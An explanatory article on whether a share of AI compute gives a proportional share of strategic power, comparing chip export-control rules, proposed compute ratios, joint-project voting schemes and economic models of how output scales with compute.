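# Does a share of AI compute give a proportional share of strategic power?

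## Compute, shares of compute and what proportional power would mean

Compute is the capacity of computer chips to do the calculations that artificial intelligence (AI) systems need. The word also means the number of calculations a developer uses for a given task. Developers want a great deal of compute, few firms make the chips, and governments already decide who may buy some of them. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed dividing compute among states or firms in fixed proportions, so that one side would hold, say, a tenth of the total and the other nine tenths.

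Anyone who offers or accepts a share of AI compute needs to judge how much strategic power it would bring. Strategic power is the ability of a state or firm to get its way against the resistance of others by military, economic or political means. A tenth of the compute may bring far less than a tenth of this power, or somewhat more, though the simplest view is that the two shares are equal.

### Chips and H100-equivalents

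An AI chip is a processor that does very many calculations at once, which suits AI systems because most of their calculations can run in parallel. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, says these chips are far more effective for this work than the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are leading examples. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units but over 66% of the computing capacity.

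AI chips differ too much in quality for a plain count to measure compute, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. In its *AI Chip Sales* database, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (calculations on numbers of eight binary digits) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

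These rates come from specification sheets, and performance in use can differ. A developer also has to make thousands of chips work as one machine. The RAND commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) estimates that a Chinese developer might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The Huawei cluster would use more energy and be harder to engineer, and Nvidia's networking software has no Chinese equal. Two holders with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore get different amounts of work out of them.

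The totals are also rough. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction from the middle estimate. If the total for a holder with an estimated 10% share were off by a factor of 1.5, and everyone else's total were exact, the true share could be between about 7% and 14%.

### Training, inference and research

Holders of compute use it in three ways. Training compute is used to make a model. Inference compute runs the finished model, and more of it lets more copies work at once or lets each copy reason longer about a problem. Research compute is used to find better methods, both by running experiments and by running AI systems that do research themselves.

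The training run that produces a released model uses a small part of its developer's compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final training runs. Its estimates for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, are 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and the shares of actual calculations may differ because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026). If the 2024 proportion still held, final training runs used about a twentieth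 of OpenAI's total compute that year.

A rival with a tenth of the compute could therefore match such a run by devoting half of its own stock to it, but it would have little left for anything else. In RAND's comparison of compute to factory equipment, a firm with few production lines can still build one flagship product, but it cannot build many, try out new ones, or supply a world market. Comparing each side's best model will therefore miss most of what the larger holder gains from its compute.

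A total also doesn't show how quickly its holder could redirect the compute. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, proposes two measures. "National Inference Compute" would be the rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would be the time between a government's decision to commandeer compute and that compute running. A state with a large stock scattered among private firms might be slow to mobilize it in a crisis.

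### Why people propose to divide compute

AI also depends on data, algorithms (the methods for building and training models) and talented people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares these inputs with compute on four properties: whether outsiders can detect the input, whether its owner can exclude others from it, whether it can be measured, and whether a few suppliers control it. The paper rates compute high on all four properties and none of the other inputs high on any.

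Compute differs most sharply from methods. Only one developer can use a chip at a time, whereas anyone can copy a published method at almost no cost. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do with people. But chips sit in large buildings that use a lot of power, and they come through a very narrow supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

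Even so, it is hard in practice to count chips or keep a rival from getting them. Huawei used a Chinese proxy company to obtain about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing) from TSMC in breach of American export rules, and RAND estimates their combined computing power at roughly that of a million H100s. Outsiders also disagree about how many chips Huawei can make. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration estimated Huawei's capacity for 2025 at 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

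A deeper objection is that the ease of counting compute is not evidence of its importance. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of controls on AI as a weapon, argues that compute became the shorthand for advanced capability partly because officials could count and control it, and that policy based on this shorthand has blind spots. Some models assume the connection between compute and power. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) treats a nation's total computing power as determining its national power in AI, and leaves out improvements in training methods.

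Developers' spending is better evidence that compute is important. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from an AI policy institute, likens compute to oil and steel and cites a report that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. The essay also responds to the argument that scarcity makes developers inventive, saying that if this were so, companies would be selling off their chips, but they are buying more. This is a good reply, but it shows only that more compute is better than less, and doesn't establish whether the benefit is proportional to the amount.

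### From a share of compute to power

RAND explains the proportional view by treating AI systems as virtual employees. On this view, a country with roughly ten times the compute can field proportionally more of them in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research. Compute gives capability, meaning what the AI systems can do, capability gives output, such as software, scientific results, goods and weapons, and output gives strategic power. Each of these three steps can fail to be proportional.

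Scaling laws link compute to capability by describing how a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its developer adds compute and data. Sastry and colleagues note, however, that ability at a particular task can still appear suddenly. Developers with better methods also get more capability from the same chips.

Turning AI capability into useful output also requires, among other things, laboratories, factories and organisations willing to change. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well the armed forces assimilate it. A country with a tenth of the compute could have more than a tenth of the power if its bureaucracy moves quickly.

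The last link, from output to power, is the least regular. A state that can answer any attack with nuclear weapons can refuse the demands of a much richer one. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a lead in AI might undo this protection by making military hardware so cheap to develop and build that a disarming first strike becomes realistic. Even a modest difference in capability can matter a great deal, and Pruet and colleagues give planning depth as an example. Some military moves look attractive but turn out badly many steps later. A side that can plan past that point can set such moves as traps, and an opponent that can't plan that far can't avoid them.

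A single number can summarise how far a relation departs from proportionality. This is the elasticity, written *k*:

output ratio = (compute ratio)^*k*

Take one holder with 10% of the compute and another with 90%, a compute ratio of 1 to 9.

| Elasticity *k* | Output ratio | Smaller holder's part of the combined output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 to 81 | about 1.2% |

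If *k* = 1, a share of compute gives an equal share of power. If *k* is above 1, the larger holder gets more than a proportional share, and if it is below 1, the smaller holder does. The same formula can describe each link in the chain from compute to power, and the exponents then multiply. For example, if capability rose with the square root of compute (0.5), output in proportion to capability (1) and power with the square of output (2), the overall exponent would be 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. Power would be proportional to compute even though two of the links were not proportional, so evidence about one link cannot establish whether the overall relation is proportional.

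If *k* is constant, the formula depends only on the ratio of compute, so 10 chips against 90 gives the same result as 10 million against 90 million. That is hard to believe if some tasks need a minimum amount of compute. The result also depends on how the other 90% is divided. At *k* = 2, a united rival has 81 times the output of the smaller holder, but nine separate rivals with 10% each have only the same output as that holder. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI was probably still slightly ahead of every other leading developer.

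Under increasing returns to scale, doubling all inputs more than doubles output, which pushes *k* above 1. A capability threshold is a level of ability below which a system is of little use for some purpose and above which it is of great use. A holder that falls just short of the threshold can be left with almost nothing. Compounding occurs when AI output feeds back into AI research or the wider economy and the larger holder grows at a faster rate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains that if both holders grew exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them would stay the same.

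Diminishing returns help the smaller holder, because the more chips a holder already has, the less each additional chip adds. Diffusion, the spread of methods from the leader to others, also helps. Researchers gossip and change jobs, and laboratories reconstruct one another's results from public information. Laboratories can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Denain and Wu report that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges with its model Claude for this purpose.

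However, diffusion spreads methods without redistributing chips. If both sides had equally good models and used their compute alike, the leader, with 90% of the compute, could still run nine copies for every one the follower ran with its 10%. The follower can narrow that ratio only by skipping research that the leader has to do. Suppose the leader spends half of its compute on research and training, while the follower copies the results using almost no compute and puts its whole 10% into inference. The leader then runs 4.5 copies for every one of the follower's. This is an extreme case, and it leaves the follower dependent on whatever results leak from the leader.

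### Unfair, unstable and decisive splits

A split of compute is unfair if it gives someone less than a standard of justice requires. The standard might be equal shares for all states, shares by population, or shares by contribution to the technology. Someone who accepts one of these standards may call a tenth of the compute unfair even where *k* is 0.5 and that tenth produces a quarter of the output.

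A division of compute is unstable if at least one party expects to do better by breaking it, or by attacking, than by keeping to it. Pruet and colleagues consider two nations, one of them permanently behind in AI. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the nation behind has little reason to attack, because war would leave it worse off and it can live with the gap. If AI abruptly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the nation behind may see striking first as the lesser harm. The same division of chips could hold in the gradual case and break down in the abrupt one. An equal division, which many people would call fair, could also break down if each side feared that a few hidden data centres would give the other a decisive advantage.

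A decisive split is one that lets the larger holder dominate the others outright. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has this advantage if its lead, in technology and other respects, is great enough for "complete world domination", as quoted by Forethought. This standard is so high that being able to destroy an opponent does not meet it if the opponent can destroy you in return. What meets the standard also changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

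Bostrom's definition concerns only ability. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, adds political will, so the holder must be able, and plausibly willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. The early Cold War shows why one might include political will. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several senior officers argued for a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower balked at the expected number of deaths.

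There is no set share of compute or output at which an advantage becomes decisive. An 81-to-1 advantage in output might not be decisive against a state whose missile submarines would survive a first strike, while a much smaller lead might be enough if it included a reliable way to find those submarines.

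## Proposals and rules that fix who gets how much compute

Nobody knows what share of compute would be decisive, but officials and researchers have put numbers on who should hold how much. Some set chip quotas, and others set a ratio between two countries, a division of votes in a shared project, or a ceiling on the size of a training run. Few argue openly for a particular relation between compute and power, but the numbers they chose make sense only if some such relation holds.

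### The national quotas of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with some exceptions. Companies from eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect to be refused licences. The rule set quotas for all other countries, including India and Iceland.

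The quota was measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could have up to 790 million TPP installed by the end of 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s, and the United States could double this for a government that promised to protect the chips. The quota didn't depend on population or wealth, so India and Iceland had the same limit.

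The national quota applied only to buyers that had not passed a security review. A company that passed had a separate limit in each country, which rose from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). By then a single approved company could have held over six times the quota of the country it operated in, and a country could have several such companies.

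The rule also limited where the big cloud companies could build. An approved company from the United States or one of the eighteen allies could put at most 25% of its computing power outside that group, and at most 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put no more than 70,000 in Brazil, for example.

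The bureau set the company quotas about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. It reasoned that the worst dangers arise at the frontier, and that a country a year behind gets most of the economic benefit without them. This argument depends on a capability threshold and a lag, and a country's share of the world's compute hardly matters to it. But a limit on cluster size delays a determined developer more than it stops one, because the number of calculations in a training run is the size of the cluster multiplied by the time it runs. A company with half the chips can do the same run in about twice the time.

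The rule was never enforced. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a law firm's notice, reports that on 13 May 2025 the bureau announced it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Companies were due to start complying two days later. The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026.

### A tenth of the American total

The diffusion rule left in place the policy of refusing chip sales to China. By the summer of 2025, the Trump administration wanted to sell China some chips, which raised the question of how many. That August, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), proposed in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that China's total AI compute be held to 10% of the American total (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). China would then have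 at most one eleventh, or about 9%, of the two countries' combined compute.

Moolenaar counts both the chips that China makes and the chips that foreign companies sell to it. For each licence application, officials would consider how much the sale would add to this total. They would block sales when the American lead fell below 10 to 1 and allow them again when it rose above that. However, the rule would control only American sales. If Huawei's own production took China past a tenth of the American total, Washington could stop all exports and still miss the ratio, unless American companies built faster.

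The letter also proposes a limit on quality. American firms could sell China only chips that are at most marginally better than the best chip China produces in commercial quantities, judged on processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. Moolenaar later put this limit into a bill. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards* explains that the Commerce Secretary would have to publish regular measurements of China's AI hardware, which would determine the limit.

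Moolenaar wants to cap the total as well because, he argues, earlier controls focused too much on particular chips, and a buyer can make up for lower quality with quantity. He wants an "overwhelming and ever-widening gap" in compute. A 10-to-1 rule could produce one if the gap is measured as a difference, but not if it is measured as a ratio. If the United States grows from 100 units to 1,000 and China from 10 to 100, the difference rises from 90 units to 900, but the ratio stays at 10 to 1. Under the elasticity formula, the American advantage in output would not widen.

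Moolenaar also wants Chinese developers to keep depending on American hardware. That dependence is a second route to power, but it conflicts with the first, because each chip sold to China increases both what the United States could threaten to withhold and China's own compute.

### Half of American H200 sales

The administration adopted a looser rule that uses a different measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as an H100 but more and faster memory. The bureau previously presumed it would refuse to license such chips for China. It now decides case by case, and exporters must meet several conditions. The exports must not delay American customers' orders, no military user may have access to the chips,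 and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment.

Another condition limits the total TPP of each chip model exported to China and Macau to 50% of the TPP of that model that customers in the United States have received since it went on sale. This limit, often described as a ratio of 2 to 1, applies to each model separately, so its effect on the two countries' total compute depends on how much of American compute the model makes up. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. If a model makes up 10 of the American units, China may buy up to 5, which would lower the overall ratio from 10 to 1 to about 6.7 to 1. If the model makes up 50 of the American units, China may buy up to 25, which would lower the ratio to less than 3 to 1.

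The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, estimated that the rule would let China buy up to 850,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. It put total H200 sales at two million and assumed that 85% went to American customers. Including a similar chip from AMD would bring the figure to nearly 900,000. Because each chip model has its own allowance, the figure could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if the administration licensed every chip that the rule newly makes eligible. CNAS thought this less likely because it expected approvals only for chips on which the government collects a 25% fee.

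The bureau says it wants to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States, but it gives no reason for choosing 50% over 20% or 80%. Treating the rule as a safeguard assumes that being ahead matters much more than the size of the lead. That would be reasonable if power rose slowly with compute. But if the elasticity were 2, a fall in the compute ratio from 10 to 1 to 6.7 to 1 would cut the American advantage in output from 100 to 1 to about 44 to 1.

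### Why a national ratio is hard to estimate

Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Noah Tan of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in AI Frontiers in April 2026, accept that the administration will sell chips to China and propose two limits to keep it from giving up too much. American firms could sell chips as good as China's best widely available chip, but only in quantities that leave the United States with about 8 or 9 times China's total compute. They chose this target to leave room for some exports, since it is slightly below the present ratio, which they estimate at between 9 and 12 to 1.

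The uncertainty about the present ratio is as large as the room they want to leave. If the true ratio is 9 to 1, a target of 9 to 1 allows no sales until American compute grows. If it is 12 to 1, a target of 8 to 1 lets China increase its compute by half. An official who doesn't know which ratio is true can't tell whether a given order complies with the policy.

To work out the ratio, analysts need to know how many chips China already has, makes, legally imports and smuggles in, and how long the chips last. The conflicting estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 (200,000 chips or 800,000) show how much an error could matter to Moolenaar's cap. His letter compares the lower figure with the roughly 14 million AI chips that American companies were deploying that year, which gives 1.4% by number of chips. The higher figure gives 5.7%, which would use up more than half of a 10% allowance before China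 had imported anything.

Weighting the chips by quality lowers China's share but doesn't remove the disagreement. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. That range still spans a factor of two, and it covers only one year's production, whereas a cap on total compute applies to a country's whole stock, including chips it bought before the controls. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the United States tightened its rules in 2023.

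Moolenaar proposes that the intelligence agencies produce an estimate every year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies are not set up for this commercial work, and that a mistake in an annual figure would affect a whole year's orders. Because the chips last several years, the effects would continue after the figure was corrected. They argue that since some error is certain, officials must decide which error they would rather make. If officials fear Chinese progress most, they should aim for a higher ratio than they think they need, and if they fear lost sales most, they should aim for a lower one.

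This seems right. The United States can choose its own margin of safety when it sets such a ratio alone, but in an agreement between the two countries, China would want a margin in the other direction. An estimate that is uncertain by a third would also leave each side room to claim that the other is over the limit.

### Chips that someone else uses

All of these ratios also depend on which country each chip is counted under. If a Chinese company rents 100,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre, they add to China's total only if chips are counted by user rather than by location. Moolenaar's sum of Chinese production and imports excludes them, although he would apply his quality limit to rented chips.

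For years, American law did not treat renting out remote access to chips as exporting them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014. A company could therefore rent chips to customers in countries where it could not legally ship them.

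The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a new licence requirement on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another embargoed country. Data centres already providing this computing power have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt. The document also repealed the diffusion rule, but it now requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies.

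A large amount means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This limit is an absolute quantity, not a ratio between countries, and applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work over a network. On this wording, Chinese companies could still use smaller amounts in many separate data centres. They could run many copies of a finished model this way, but it would be a poor way to train a large one because the chips must work together during training. The rule therefore restricts training compute much more than inference compute, even though the bureau wants to restrict both.

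Counting compute by user assumes that power goes to whoever runs the calculations. This is mostly true of training, because the customer can keep the trained model. It is less true of daily use. Rented compute gives its user the same output as owned compute, but the data centre's owner, or the government with authority over it, can cut off access.

### Votes in a joint project

Governments could also share one stock of compute and divide control of it. The philosopher William MacAskill drafts such a plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill models the plan on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly built a satellite network from the 1960s. He expects many of the details to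 be wrong and offers them as a basis for criticism.

The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would vote according to their equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Other countries and companies could buy a further 23%, and the last 10% would go to countries that neither train their own frontier models nor attack members.

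Suppose for the moment that all the equity carries votes, so that the rest of the world has 48%. Under simple majority rule, the United States wins every vote, however the others combine. Voting theorists call a member in this position a dictator. The others still get a share of the profits, but they have no more control with 48% than they would with 1%. In the elasticity formula, this is the extreme case in which *k* is infinite and the slightly larger holder gets everything.

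MacAskill would require a simple majority for most decisions and two thirds of the votes for major ones. Major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), what values it should have, and any change to the treaty. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it would need almost 15 points more to pass a major decision. The other eight founders together would have 15%, so all of them would have to agree if nobody else did. All the countries other than the United States would have 48%, so they could not pass a major decision without it, but just over a third of the votes would be enough to block one.

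MacAskill's main text also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to a decision. With nine founders, this means six, so any four could block it. If the eight smaller founders had equal stakes, four of them would hold only 7.5% of the equity.

| Voting rule | Can the US decide alone? | Can the others decide without the US? | Who can block the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Yes | No | Nobody |
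| Two thirds of votes | No | No | Others with over a third of votes |
| Two thirds of votes and of founding members | No | No | Others with over a third of votes, or any four founders |

The draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves out the test of founding members, which could let the United States make major decisions alone as well. Companies that buy equity get no votes. If they bought the whole 23% on sale, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of that, just over the two thirds required. The treaty also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes either. In that case, companies would need to buy only 12% of the equity for the United States to reach two thirds. The treaty could prevent this by requiring two thirds of all equity, including equity without votes,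 or by restoring the test of founding members.

A supermajority rule also protects only the decisions it lists. The list does not include how the project divides its compute between research and running finished models, so the member with 52% could decide that alone. This is a large power to leave to one member, because the split affects how fast the project advances.

MacAskill would back the votes with hardware guarantees, in case the United States creates AGI and then seizes the data centres. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and using the weights would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These guarantees rest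 on the view that physical control of chips and weights gives power regardless of how the treaty allocates votes.

The plan assumes that having much more compute than outsiders would give the project a decisive lead. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, and the draft treaty limits outside training runs to 10^27 FLOP (calculations) unless the project approves a larger one. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill wants the lead so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments.

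### Equal ceilings

A different approach gives every country the same limit. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction, no matter who builds it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of such AI until it is safe.

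One proposal would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the proposed limit. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and would be monitored. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

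An H100 running at half its peak 8-bit rate does about 10^15 calculations a second. At that rate, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach the monitored threshold and two years to reach the banned one, so a cluster small enough to escape inspection could break the ban only very slowly. A thousand H100s could reach the banned threshold in about twelve days. Any country that can afford a thousand chips could therefore train as large a model as the agreement permits, and a country with a million could not train a larger one without breaking it.

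The limits apply only to training, though, and Scher and colleagues want people to keep using today's AI systems. Under an equal ceiling, a country with more chips would lose its advantage in training but could still run more copies of those systems.

The ceiling also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better methods too, and enforce this through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. Compliance with this restriction is much harder to verify than a count of chips. They admit that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, so they set the threshold low. They also see the loss of the American lead as a drawback, but accept it because they think relative shares of power matter little if the race will probably kill everyone.

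### Shares for individuals and poorer states

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in a podcast interview in May 2024 that "universal basic compute" might one day replace universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of a future model's compute and could use it, sell it or give it away. Altman offered this as a passing thought and gave no amounts or plan for carrying it out.

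The slices would be small at present, since the largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, or one for every 400 people in the world. A slice would also be a claim on machines that somebody else owns, running a model that somebody else trained. It could bring its holder a good income if AI became very productive, but it would bring little strategic power. People who needed money would sell their slices to those who already had compute.

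Poorer states are in a similar position under the plans above. The diffusion rule gave them permission to buy chips, but 50,000 H100s would have cost about $1.6 billion at the 2025 price. MacAskill's plan gives countries in good standing 10% of the project's equity for free, with half split equally and half by population. If about 185 countries qualified, each would get less than 0.03% of the project from the equal half, and India would get about 1% from the population half. The qualifying countries would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

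States outside the project would not get compute, because the draft treaty would let only members buy H100s or better chips. They would receive part of the proceeds of AI, but would have to rely on the members to keep paying. MacAskill calls the restricted membership unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control.

### The terms compared

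The right-hand column of this table gives the relation between compute and power that must hold for each set of terms to make sense. Most of the documents do not state this relation.

| Proposal or rule | Unit | Ratio or limit | Assumption about compute and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security, diffusion rule, January 2025 (repealed) | TPP installed | 790 million per country to 2027; more for approved companies | The main danger is at the frontier, so a lag of a year is enough |
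| House Select Committee on the CCP, August 2025 | Total national compute | China at most 10% of the US | Total quantity gives power, even if each chip is inferior |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, H200 rule, January 2026 | TPP sold, for each chip model | China at most 50% of US sales | Staying ahead matters more than the size of the lead |
| AI Frontiers, April 2026 | National stock of chips, weighted by quality | US 8 or 9 to China's 1 | A slightly smaller lead keeps most of the advantage |
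| Bureau of Industry and Security, remote-access rule, November 2026 | TPP provided by a data centre or linked group | 12 million without a licence | Power goes to the user of a chip, wherever it is |
| Forethought, January 2026 | Votes, by equity | US 52%; two thirds for major decisions | Control of one leading project is decisive, and votes need physical guarantees |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | FLOP in a training run | 10^24 for everyone | Beyond some scale, AI endangers all sides whatever their shares |
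| Universal basic compute, May 2024 | Slice of compute per person | Equal slices | Compute is a source of income |

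## Models in which output grows faster than compute

A government can conclude little from a 10% cap or a 2-to-1 ratio until it knows how output depends on compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in the Epoch AI article *Train once, deploy many*, derive this relation from two assumptions about how AI systems turn compute into work. In their model, a minority share of compute produces much less than a proportional share of output.

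The argument starts from a difference between people and software. Every new surgeon needs years of training, but a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as it has chips for. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, while running a copy takes only a few dozen.

If such a developer's stock of chips doubles, it can run twice as many copies of its present model, which doubles its output. It can also use the larger stock to train a better model, which gets more work out of each calculation. By doing both, it more than doubles its output.

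Human economies have increasing returns too. Twice as many people with twice the capital produce twice as much using existing technology, and the extra researchers among them also improve the technology. Erdil and Besiroglu think an AI workforce would benefit from this too, and would have a second source of increasing returns because developers can copy a trained model but not a trained person.

### From two assumptions to an exponent

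Let *T* be the compute a developer spends on training, *I* the compute it spends on inference, and f(T, I) the resulting output, such as lines of code of a given quality. The first assumption is that running twice as many copies of the same model produces twice as much:

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

Here g(T) is the output that a model with training compute *T* gets from each unit of inference compute.

The second assumption is that a developer can trade training for inference at a constant rate. If it divides its training compute by any factor *x*, it can keep its output the same by multiplying its inference compute by x^c:

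f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

The number *c* measures how much inference it takes to replace training. A developer that cuts training to a tenth needs ten times the inference if *c* is 1, but only about three times as much if *c* is 0.5. Training is therefore more valuable when *c* is high.

The second assumption holds for every *x*, so we can set *x* equal to *T*, which gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, this equals g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c.

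Output can be thought of as the number of finished tasks. If *c* is 1, a model with twice the training compute does each task with half the inference compute. Doubling training compute therefore doubles the number of tasks, and doubling inference compute doubles it again.

Suppose a holder has total compute *C* and spends a fraction *q* of it on training. Then T = qC and I = (1 − q)C, which gives

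output = constant × q^c × (1 − q) × C^(1+c)

The elasticity of output with respect to total compute is thus 1 + *c*. The choice of *q* changes how much a holder produces but not this elasticity.

The best choice of *q* is also the same for large and small holders. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* shows that a developer needs the least compute to reach a given performance when it uses c/(1 + c) of its compute for training, which is half if *c* is 1 and a third if *c* is 0.5. For example, if *c* is 1, a developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could get the same result from 10 and 10, with about a fifth of the compute. Two rivals that want the same kind of output therefore have reason to divide their chips in the same proportions, even if one has many more chips than the other.

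### What a minority share produces

If both sides divide their chips the same way, *q* cancels out and the output ratio equals the compute ratio raised to the power 1 + *c*. For a holder with 20% of the compute, the compute ratio is 1 to 4. With *c* = 1, the output ratio is 1 to 16, so the smaller holder produces 1/17 of the combined output, or about 6%. With *c* = 0.5, the output ratio is 1 to 8, so the smaller holder produces 1/9, or about 11%.

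| Share of compute | Share of output, *c* = 0.5 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 21.9% | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 30.8% | 26.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The loss is severe for small shares of compute and mild for shares near half. A holder with 40% of the compute produces nearly a third of the output at *c* = 1, but under Moolenaar's proposed cap China would produce about 1% of the two countries' combined output.

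Dividing compute also lowers total output. At *c* = 1, each of two equal halves produces a quarter of what the whole would produce, so together they produce half. At *c* = 0.5, they produce about 71%. This happens because each side uses compute on its own training run and gets a worse model than the two could have trained together.

An uneven split wastes less output than an even one. With 100 units of compute and *c* = 1, a pooled project would produce 100², or 10,000 units of output, while separate holders with 90 and 10 units of compute would produce 8,100 and 100. Giving the smaller holder's 10 units to the larger holder would raise the larger holder's output by 1,900, 19 times the 100 that the smaller holder gets from them. The smaller holder might do better by renting out its chips than by using them, provided it could rely on being paid.

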